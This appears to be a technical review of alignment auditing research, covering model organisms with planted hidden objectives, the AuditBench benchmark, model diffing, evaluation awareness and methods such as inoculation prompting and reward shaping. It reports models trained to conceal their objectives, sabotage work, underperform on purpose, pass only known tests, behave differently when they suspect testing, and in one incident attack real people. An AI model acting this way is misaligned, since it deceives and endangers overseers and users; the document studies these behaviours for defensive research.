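When an auditor reports three unintended behaviours in a real model, nobody knows how many others the audit missed or whether all three are real. Researchers therefore train known behaviours into a model and give it to an auditor who does not know what they are. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The audit's score should include both the share of planted behaviours that the auditor finds and the number of reported behaviours that the model does not have.

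False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose an auditor flags 90% of the models with a hidden fault and 20% of the sound ones. If one model in ten has a fault, 100 audits will produce 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones. Measuring the false alarm rate requires sound models among the test cases, and researchers often leave them out.

### A model that exploited reward-model biases

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever reward models supposedly overrate, and to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the objective.

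*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first learned about 52 supposed reward-model biases from invented documents. Later training stages taught it to act on most of them, for example by recommending films, giving numbers needless decimal places, or adding a country's population in brackets. One supposed bias was a heavy penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment was part of the objective. The researchers left a few biases out of the later stages. A model that exploits those as well has learned the general aim of exploiting biases, not just a set of specific behaviours.

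Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues recount in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that active SAE features were among the clues that led teams to the objective. The SAE's training data had included the invented documents, an advantage an outside auditor might lack. Unusual prompts revealed less. Samples revealed something about the biases 1.2% of the time when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4% of the time when it continued a description of the assistant.

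People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so both figures may overstate their ability.

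The replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues is closer to ordinary preference training. They taught Llama 3.3 70B the habits with DPO, pairing responses that exploited many biases with responses that exploited few. The resulting model also exploited biases that were missing from its pairs, more than a version trained by SFT on the high-scoring responses did. In a ready-made SAE, whose training had not included the invented documents, one feature was active when the model recommended a film, urged people to vote or added a population figure. A single feature behind such unrelated habits is a good clue. In the original Llama, however, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so a label based on that model would have been misleading. The researchers did not test whether an auditor would have noticed the feature.

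### AuditBench

Testing an auditing method on one model cannot show whether it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others appear only on certain subjects. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invent citations on AI safety.

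Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. When asked, the document models admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained every model not to admit it, half of them with SFT and half with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively.

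The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
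| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing answers from set opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They use a helper model that writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them and returns the results. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat.

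This scoring ignores false reports. An agent can list nine behaviours that the model lacks and still succeed with the tenth, but a developer would have to check all ten. Every model in the test also had a planted behaviour to find. Some of the wrong guesses may describe real behaviours of the original Llama, which the researchers did not remove.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged each tool's output on its own, without the agent. Tools that revealed a behaviour in this test often did not raise the agent's success rate, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

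Part of the explanation is that the agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. For behaviours that the helper-model version reliably revealed in document models, the plain version led to success only about 15% of the time.

Noisy tools harmed the agent's investigations. When the agent had Petri's transcripts to read, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and many of its questions followed up concerns raised in the transcripts, such as self-preservation. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a behaviour about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

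Even when the agent had relevant evidence, it still had to think of the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that passed only the known test cases and presented them as complete solutions. The SAE tool listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Someone who reads a list of features from a preference dataset also has to work out which behaviour the features suggest.

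A stronger agent would probably do better at all of this. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow.

### Why interpretability tools helped on easier models

Five of the tools, including SAEs, steering and activation oracles, read or changed activations. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document models trained against confession with SFT, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation models trained the same way, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. When the training used KTO instead, the tools' average success rate was lower than that of ordinary chat, by 3.5 points for document models and 3.8 for conversation models.

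This may be largely because the SAE tool and the activation oracles use activations from 50 generic questions. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own hostility to regulation may represent that subject even when nobody has raised it, while a model trained on conversations may do so only when the subject comes up. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that plain text completion also worked far better on models trained on documents.

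SAEs had their clearest success on a document model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. Ordinary chat identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance, raised that to 8. The result deserves some caution because this model was one of the 12, out of 56, on which the researchers had tuned their tools. All 12 also had the weaker, SFT-based training against confession, which may have helped the tools on the models where they did best. Activation oracles found the same behaviour in 14 runs, and two of the helper-model tools found it in 15.

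### How planting a behaviour changes its visibility

AuditBench models differ both in how strongly they show their behaviours and in how they learned them, so the two effects are hard to separate. In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues separated them by planting each behaviour in seven ways and adjusting the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. They used small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models, with about a billion parameters each, and gave each model one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations.

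Six of the methods add training to a finished model. They use DPO, example conversations or documents, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh repeats OLMo's original DPO stage with some of the preference data changed, so the model learns the quirk along with everything else it learns at that stage. For the Italian food quirk, the researchers rewrote existing preference pairs. Of all the planted behaviours described here, those planted by this seventh method are the most similar to off-target learning.

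Behaviours in the integrated version were also among the hardest to detect. Activation oracles and steering scored lowest or second lowest on this version in nearly every comparison. The logit lens, which translates activations into words, was an exception for the Italian food behaviour. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

The comparison may be part of the reason. In the main experiments, the methods compared each model with the one it was trained from. When the quirk is trained in last, the difference between the two is mostly the quirk. For an integrated model, the difference presumably also includes other effects of DPO, such as changes in formatting. The result would be no less relevant, because a developer who audits a real DPO run has the same difficulty.

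Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models of the same architecture. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. Developers often train models on other models' answers, so quirks that are this hard to detect may be common outside the laboratory.

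Mixing in unrelated data, a popular way to make a test more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, the oracles did clearly worse with the added data in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. Changing the source of the data had a larger effect. The order of the training data hardly mattered, at least for the cake quirk, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the results.

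A benchmark score therefore depends on both the tool and the recipe used to make the test models. AuditBench's best tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on document models, depending on how the models were trained not to confess, so it must have averaged about 31% on conversation models. If the benchmark had three conversation models for every document model, the same tool would have scored about 45%. Nobody knows which mixture resembles the faults of real models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several recipes, including students of DPO-trained models, and matching the versions on how strongly they show the behaviour. Their own models are very small and have harmless quirks, so the size of these effects in a large model is unknown.

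### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing is the search for what training has changed in a model. It suits preference training because developers always have the checkpoint from just before it. Some versions train an SAE, or a related network called a crosscoder, to find features that differ between two models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, notes a shared concern about whether such features are faithful to the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents the method as a first step that other tests must follow.

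Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do without activations altogether. They run both models over ordinary web text and, at each position x, compute for every token v

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_after(v, x) − ℓ_before(v, x)

where ℓ is the logit, the score that the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. They record the tokens with the largest increases at each position and count which ones recur. An increase of 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4 relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. If "cake" rises from one chance in 10,000 to about seven, it will still rarely appear in the model's answers, but it will stand out in the differences.

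On a model with planted reward-model biases, one pass of the method over the text produced words related to about a third of the biases, without anyone having to suspect them first. The method also outperformed an earlier one based on activation differences, even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated to the planted subject.

Another of their results shows how easily a test can give a method credit for detecting the wrong thing. They applied the method to a model trained on invented documents about cakes and computer code, and grouped the tokens that rose together. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings. Diffing had picked up traces of how the content was planted as well as the content itself, and a fault learned from ordinary preference pairs would not leave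 those traces.

The pattern from AuditBench recurs in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. One of the paper's methods, which keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, substantially improved on earlier methods for document models but stayed near the baseline for conversation models. A second method, which amplifies differences in logits, performed about as well and can use a reference model with safety instructions in its prompt instead of the earlier checkpoint.

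*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. This brings the behaviour out more in models that already have it, and it distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. The method doesn't require an earlier checkpoint, but auditors must already suspect a particular behaviour, and training too many parameters makes the difference disappear.

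### Overt saboteurs and benign models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's January 2026 test of its own release audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

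Bowman classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model a probability below 50%. The automated tester on its own identified only the most blatant saboteur. It nearly always flagged the other two saboteurs' sabotage in its summaries of single transcripts, but it omitted this from its overall report, and the two models' average scores were no higher than the benign models' scores. All five models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, and the clear cases were hard to spot among the vague ones in thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the clear cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

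The result is good evidence that such an audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. It gives little information about the rate of false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of benign models would still clear two in a row about half the time. The researchers also did not train the sabotaging models to hide their behaviour, and they expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to detect.

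Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game that supports that expectation. The auditors had to distinguish two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks from three benign ones, and to name the tasks. They classified one of the five models correctly.

### Planted and absorbed behaviours

Behaviours that a model absorbs from preference data are probably harder to find, in some respects, than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, and that faults that emerge more diffusely may show up less clearly. Off-target learning can be very diffuse. Blank and colleagues, for example, could not trace OLMo 3's habit of giving in to users to any small group of preference pairs. A real DPO run also changes many habits slightly, and the auditor cannot assume that exactly one of them matters.

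In other respects, planted behaviours are harder to detect than those learned from preference data. Researchers train the models to deny planted behaviours, whereas ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers don't teach a model to hide habits such as overusing bullet points. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery without interpretability tools. A tool that fails on the AuditBench models that best conceal their behaviours may still detect a habit that a model shows openly but only on certain subjects, such as inventing links in answers about healthcare.

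In the existing tests, auditors also lack evidence that a developer would have. AuditBench's agent has no access to the training data, although searching the data was one of the main ways auditors succeeded in the earlier auditing game. None of these tests scores a method like that of Movva and colleagues, which uses only the preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues have released their training data, so someone could alter a known share of the pairs, run such a method on them, and see how rare a quirk must be before the method misses it. Accidental faults, such as the weakened refusals in OLMo 2, are a useful alternative to planted ones, though nobody has a complete list of the model's other faults.

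### Models that suspect a test

Most of these audits involve talking to the model, and a model may act differently if it thinks the conversation is a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

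A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more telling measure from Anthropic. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal state in each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. The judge found such influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

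Without that information, a comparison before and after training can get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of conversations and never classifies a conversation as a test. After DPO, it flatters them in 30% of ordinary conversations but in only 5% of those it classifies as tests, and it classifies half of the audit's conversations as tests. The audit will measure a rate of 17.5%, an apparent decline, even though flattery of ordinary users has risen by half.

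Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested, though good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

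An audit of the preference pairs avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the finished model behaves. Reading activations avoids it only partly, because if the activations come from test conversations, a feature that would be active with an ordinary user may be inactive. None of the planted-behaviour tests described here deliberately included models that behave well only under test, and Treutlein and colleagues list such models among the cases they have not yet tested their audit on.

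## Changing the training signal to prevent unwanted learning

Developers who find an unwanted habit in their preference data can delete or relabel the pairs responsible, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2. They can also keep the pairs and change what the model learns from them. Bhalla and colleagues treat such repairs as versions of one idea, which they call explaining away.

The term comes from reasoning about causes. Someone who finds a wet kitchen floor may suspect a leaking roof, but will suspect it less after finding a burst pipe. In preference training, what needs explaining is why some responses won. If bulleted answers often won, a model can fit the labels by learning to use bullets. But if something else, such as an instruction in the prompt, already makes bulleted answers likely during training, the model can fit the same labels with little change to its weights. Developers remove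 the instruction before release, and the model should then no longer favour bullets.

In the tilt formula, the reward is a sum of terms, one for each concept. Explaining a concept away means cancelling its term:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)] / β)

Here, s is a score for how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept, λ sets how much of the term to cancel, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Developers can cancel the term in the data, the prompt, the activations or the reward.

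### Four ways to cancel a term

Data filtering removes the examples or tokens that would reinforce the habit. Developers score each example and drop those in which the habit seems to explain the preference. If the habit is confined to a few words or symbols, they can leave out only those tokens and train on the rest of the response. Dropping whole examples also removes anything else the model could have learned from them, and leaving out tokens works poorly for a habit like a cheerful tone, which runs through an entire answer.

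In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that asks for the habit, train on the same responses, and leave the instruction out afterwards. To reduce bold type, for example, Bhalla and colleagues told the model during training to use bold heavily. The instruction's effect on a response is

A(y) = log π₀(y | x, instruction) − log π₀(y | x)

Suppose ordinary training would raise the share of bulleted answers about bread from 10% to 45%. If the instruction alone raises it to 45%, the model has nothing more to learn about bullets from the labels. The method therefore depends on an instruction that produces the habit. In the formatting experiments with DPO, only the policy saw the instruction. If the starting model π₀ had seen it too, the ratio of their probabilities for each answer would have started at 1 as usual, and each preference pair would have affected the policy as strongly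 as in ordinary training.

Activation steering during training does the same with a vector. Developers add a steering vector for the unwanted behaviour to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards that behaviour, the weights don't have to change to produce it. With persona vectors, this is called preventative steering. A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations throughout training, so the model cannot use them to fit the data.

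Reward shaping changes the score directly:

r' = r − λ · s

The two bread answers differ only in layout. Bullets add 0.2 to the reward, β is 0.1, and s is 1 for the bulleted version and 0 for the plain one. With λ = 0, the bulleted share rises from 10% to 45%. With λ = 0.1, half the reward advantage remains and the share rises only to 23%. With λ = 0.2, the two versions earn the same reward and the share stays at 10%. With λ = 0.4, it falls to 1.5%, so a developer can train against a habit as well as cancel the reward for it.

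DPO has no separate reward to edit, but the same correction fits inside its loss:

loss = −log σ(β · Δ + λ · [s(A) − s(B)])

where A is the preferred response and Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss. At the start Δ is zero. If A shows more of the habit and the added term is 1, the loss starts at 0.31 instead of 0.69, and the pair pushes the policy with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50. If A shows less of the habit and the term is −1, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the habit lost therefore count for more. A negative λ encourages the concept. Bhalla and colleagues use the opposite sign in some experiments, which anyone repeating them would have to watch for.

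This assumes that s measures only the unwanted concept. Suppose a probe for bullets also gives accurate paragraphs a score of 0.5, because accuracy and bullets occurred together in the examples used to build it. With λ = 0.2, accurate paragraphs lose 0.1 points, and at β = 0.1 their odds against inaccurate ones fall by 63%. The developers would have reduced accuracy along with bullets.

### Five planted traits

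Bhalla and colleagues first tested the methods on traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and putting goblins into explanations. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses (87,000) and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs (13,680). In the new pairs, the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one answered the same prompt neutrally. They changed the SFT data too because preference training can hardly strengthen something the model never does.

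This was enough to teach the model all five traits. The version trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to reasoning and mathematics tests. The researchers then repeated DPO on the altered pairs, using each method in turn. Every method reduced the traits substantially, but token filtering was less reliable for the broad traits. It suits the goblin trait, which consists of using particular words.

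The test favours the methods, since the researchers knew exactly which traits to look for. They also used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write the planted responses and the examples they built their vectors from. With a real dataset, a developer has to rely on an audit's description of the trait, which may be incomplete or wrong.

All five vectors detected their traits well, with F1 scores of at least 0.96 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1), but they differed widely in how well they produced the traits. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering with the overconfidence vector scored 1.58, while steering with the conflict-avoidance vector scored only 0.20. This helps to explain later differences between steering and reward shaping, because only steering needs a vector that can produce the trait as well as detect it.

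The researchers also planted excessive hedging, and one sample answer shows that a trait score can miss a factual error. A user asked about a case in which somebody forged the testimony of more than 200 doctors to make marijuana illegal. The model that had learned to hedge suggested a 1944 report on the drug, with many qualifications. After reward shaping, the model identified the case as "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", though it added that this was not exactly about forged signatures. Dudley and Stephens was actually an English murder trial about shipwrecked sailors. One answer proves little, but a judge that looks only for hedging would count this one as an improvement.

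### Formatting habits

The next experiment used the original Dolci data, where training on the preferred responses makes a model format heavily. Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables one at a time. They counted all five with a text search, so they didn't need a language model as a judge. On their scale, 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before it.

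Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, usually with little loss of general accuracy. But the result depended heavily on the instrument that supplied the scores, and every method also reduced formatting it was not aimed at. A linear probe for tables, for example, might also respond to bold type, so filtering by its scores would remove both. This is harmless if a developer wants plainer text overall, but a problem if they want to remove emoji and keep tables.

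SAE features affected other styles less but also reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues attribute both results to feature splitting. A narrow feature for bold type leaves other styles alone but misses much of the bold type. They used only one feature for each style, and a group of features would probably have worked better.

Some of the spillover may also come from the choice of probe. The linear probes used in training had F1 scores of 0.67 for bold type and 0.60 for tables, even though the researchers included another style among the negative examples to make the probes more selective. Linear probes trained on labels for individual tokens reached 0.85 and 0.89, but the researchers did not use them in the comparison. The attention probes, which also take earlier tokens into account, scored 0.93 and nearly 1.00. It would be worth testing whether better linear probes spill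 over less before concluding that the styles are inseparable inside the model.

### Restoring refusals

Refusals are a more important test, because DPO on Dolci and Tulu 3 data had made all four models examined give more harmful responses. To measure refusal, the researchers subtracted each SFT model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They projected every preferred and rejected response onto the resulting direction and kept the highest value over its tokens. They computed these scores once with the SFT model, before training, so the scores stayed fixed as the policy changed.

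Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response showed the most refusal compared with the preferred one. Reward shaping kept all the pairs and added a term that favoured refusal. Each table cell gives the share of harmful responses, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests are a demanding test because they resemble attempts to get round a safeguard.

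| Model | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Steering on preferred responses | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 5.9% / 82.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 9.4% / 91.6% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 11.6% / 99.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 17.9% / 98.4% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

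Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. General accuracy stayed within 1.1 percentage points of ordinary DPO for every method in the table, so the models kept nearly all the gains from preference training.

With reward shaping, however, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO. Compared with filtering, reward shaping on Tulu 3 70B prevented 4.7 more harmful responses per hundred harmful prompts but led to 8.4 fewer answers per hundred harmless ones. On Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 4.4 and 12.8. Most prompts that an ordinary chatbot receives are harmless, so some developers would prefer filtering. They could also use λ to choose a weaker setting between the two extremes.

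Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that filtering can amplify the opposite of an unwanted behaviour, although they say that filtering, unlike reward shaping, can only block the behaviour. After filtering, three of the models gave fewer harmful responses than before DPO, as well as fewer than after ordinary DPO. This makes sense because they deleted pairs in which a refusal lost and kept pairs in which a refusal won, so the remaining data rewarded refusal on balance.

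For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of three filtering settings, four reward-shaping settings and twelve steering settings, which may make all three methods look better than they are. The results for Olmo 3.1 32B don't have this problem because the researchers tried only one setting per method. Reward shaping still gave the fewest harmful responses on that model, and scored only 1.2 points lower than filtering on harmless requests.

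The table omits inoculation prompting because the researchers could not get consistent improvements from it, and often got none. They do not explain why. One possibility is that an instruction to comply with harmful requests has little effect on an SFT model that has learned to refuse them, and an instruction that does not change the responses cannot account for them.

### Why steering could backfire

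The steering in the table was meant to strengthen refusal, not to prevent the policy from learning a behaviour. The researchers chose pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, and steered the activations away from refusal while the policy processed that response. To fit the preference label despite the steering, the policy would have to learn to refuse more strongly.

The policy can also fit the label by changing how it represents refusal, so that the vector has less effect. To check for this, Bhalla and colleagues steered each trained model with the original refusal vector at several strengths and measured how often it refused requests from 200 held-out prompts. After training with this kind of steering, steering with the vector was less effective at making the model comply. Computing a new vector from the trained model recovered only part of the effect, so refusal had not simply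 moved to another direction. Besides working less well, the method can therefore spoil a vector that developers might want for monitoring or later steering.

The researchers then turned to the pairs that cause the damage, in which a refusal is the rejected response. If steering already makes that refusal unlikely, training on the label changes the policy's weights little, which is explaining away in the original sense. On Tulu 3 70B, this approach cut harmful responses to 8.8%, about half the rate of the first version, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. The paper's main text describes the steering on the rejected response as positive, but the results list a negative coefficient, as the argument requires.

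With steering, the policy can lower the loss merely by counteracting the steering vector. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that reward shaping avoids this problem because it does not act on any one layer. The added term changes how much each pair contributes to the loss, and the policy can adjust in whatever way fits best.

### Habits tied to particular prompts

The methods did much worse on the four narrow habits that the prompt procedure had found in Dolci. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with each method at its best setting. Lower is better in every row.

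| Habit | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise in physics answers (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not tried | 1.80 |
| Benchmarks identified | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction elements | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | not tried |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable, and it reversed just 15% of the increase. The researchers achieved it by searching the preferred responses for web addresses and removing the 9,732 matching pairs, or 3.75% of the data. The model still invented nearly ten times as many links as before DPO. It may have learned from the remaining pairs to give answers that look well sourced, and then added links because it already knew how from SFT. Goodfire expects a full repair to need other methods, such as rewriting the data.

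Reward shaping reversed a larger share of the increase in praise, 44%, but with 100 prompts the difference could be due to chance. Filtering did not help with benchmark recognition. This is less surprising if DPO mainly taught the model to talk about datasets more readily, as the pairs suggest, because many other pairs also reward longer explanations.

For the fan fiction, one filter removed every pair whose prompt used words for flatulence, about 260 pairs, and another removed a cluster about three times as large. Neither made much difference. Bhalla and colleagues then found many more examples of the genre in the SFT data, so the model already knew how to write these stories before DPO began. If the remaining pairs rewarded compliance with odd creative requests in general, they could strengthen the habit without containing any examples of it.

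### When the pairs carry too little signal

General sycophancy was also hard to change. The SFT model already scored high on a set of 15 sycophancy tests, and DPO barely changed its score. Reward shaping brought the score back to about the SFT level, but larger values of λ lowered general accuracy without reducing sycophancy.

The formula suggests why, since the correction depends on s(A) − s(B), the difference between the two responses. If both are equally sycophantic, the difference is zero and a larger λ changes nothing. When the differences are small and noisy, a larger λ mostly amplifies the noise. Refusals are easier to correct because one response in a pair often refuses and the other complies. Developers could estimate how well the correction will work before training by checking how widely s(A) − s(B) varies across the dataset.

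The researchers found a clearer signal for playfulness and tried to make the model more playful across all of Dolci. Stronger shaping made the model steadily more playful but also less capable. Average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points at the weakest of six settings, 1.4 at the third and 10.7 at the strongest. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero at the strongest setting.

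Limiting the correction to relevant pairs avoided most of this loss in accuracy. For a poetic style, the researchers applied the correction only to about 6,400 pairs in which the preferred response was creative writing, and trained on the other pairs as usual. Average accuracy stayed between 0.9 points below and 0.3 points above that of ordinary DPO, even with a multiplier twice the largest one used for playfulness. On a creative-writing benchmark, the model scored 40 Elo points higher than the ordinary DPO model, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons between the two. The same restriction might reduce the side effects of removing a habit, if the relevant pairs are easy to identify.

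### Inoculation prompting on narrow data

Earlier evidence for these methods comes mostly from small datasets designed to teach one bad behaviour. A common test uses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Dolci is a harder test because it teaches many behaviours at once, some of them desirable and closely related to the one developers want to remove.

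On narrow data, inoculation prompting can work very well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without that prompt, the models showed almost no general misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, found that an instruction works better the more strongly it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare many instructions before training and use only the most promising ones. In the largest reported test, a production run of reinforcement learning, inoculation reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

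However, the model still learns the behaviour and may show it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found it fairly easy to bring the misalignment back by telling the model that it was evil. Telling it that it wrote insecure code, or that it wrote secure code, also worked to some extent. An ordinary programming tool could easily include a prompt saying that the model writes secure code.

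*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for users who asked for it for educational purposes. The models seemed aligned in standard tests but misbehaved when the test prompt had an educational framing. The effect was less clear in GPT-4o models trained on the same data, which showed 0.3% misalignment under the educational prompt.

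*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the training instruction. Activation similarity predicted this better than comparing the text alone, so developers could use it to choose prompts for testing. Using a less natural instruction does not necessarily prevent the behaviour from returning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an invented token that marks the unwanted behaviour during training. Every prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and negating the prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often did too, although the effect varied widely between runs.

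Riché and colleagues tried to avoid the leftover triggers and the need for an effective instruction. They first trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the unwanted trait alone. They attached it to the model and kept it frozen while a second adapter learned the intended task, then discarded the first. In one test, the training data contained French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no instruction could make the original model use the cipher. With the first adapter supplying the cipher, the second learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. The two-adapter method also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting.

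Riché and colleagues' comparison covers nine such tests and five model families. It is stricter than many earlier ones because it pairs an unwanted trait with a desired one that should carry over to new prompts. When the only desired result is a narrow skill, a method that prevents all generalization looks successful. Among the older methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs, CAFT did worse on average, and a KL penalty on unrelated text did worst. The adapters did better than all the older methods, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much, and the results varied considerably between tests.

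### Preventative steering and concept ablation

Although CAFT did poorly in that comparison, removing a concept works in some settings. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction from a model's activations throughout training on insecure code. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the coding skill. Removing a random direction left misalignment at 4.4%.

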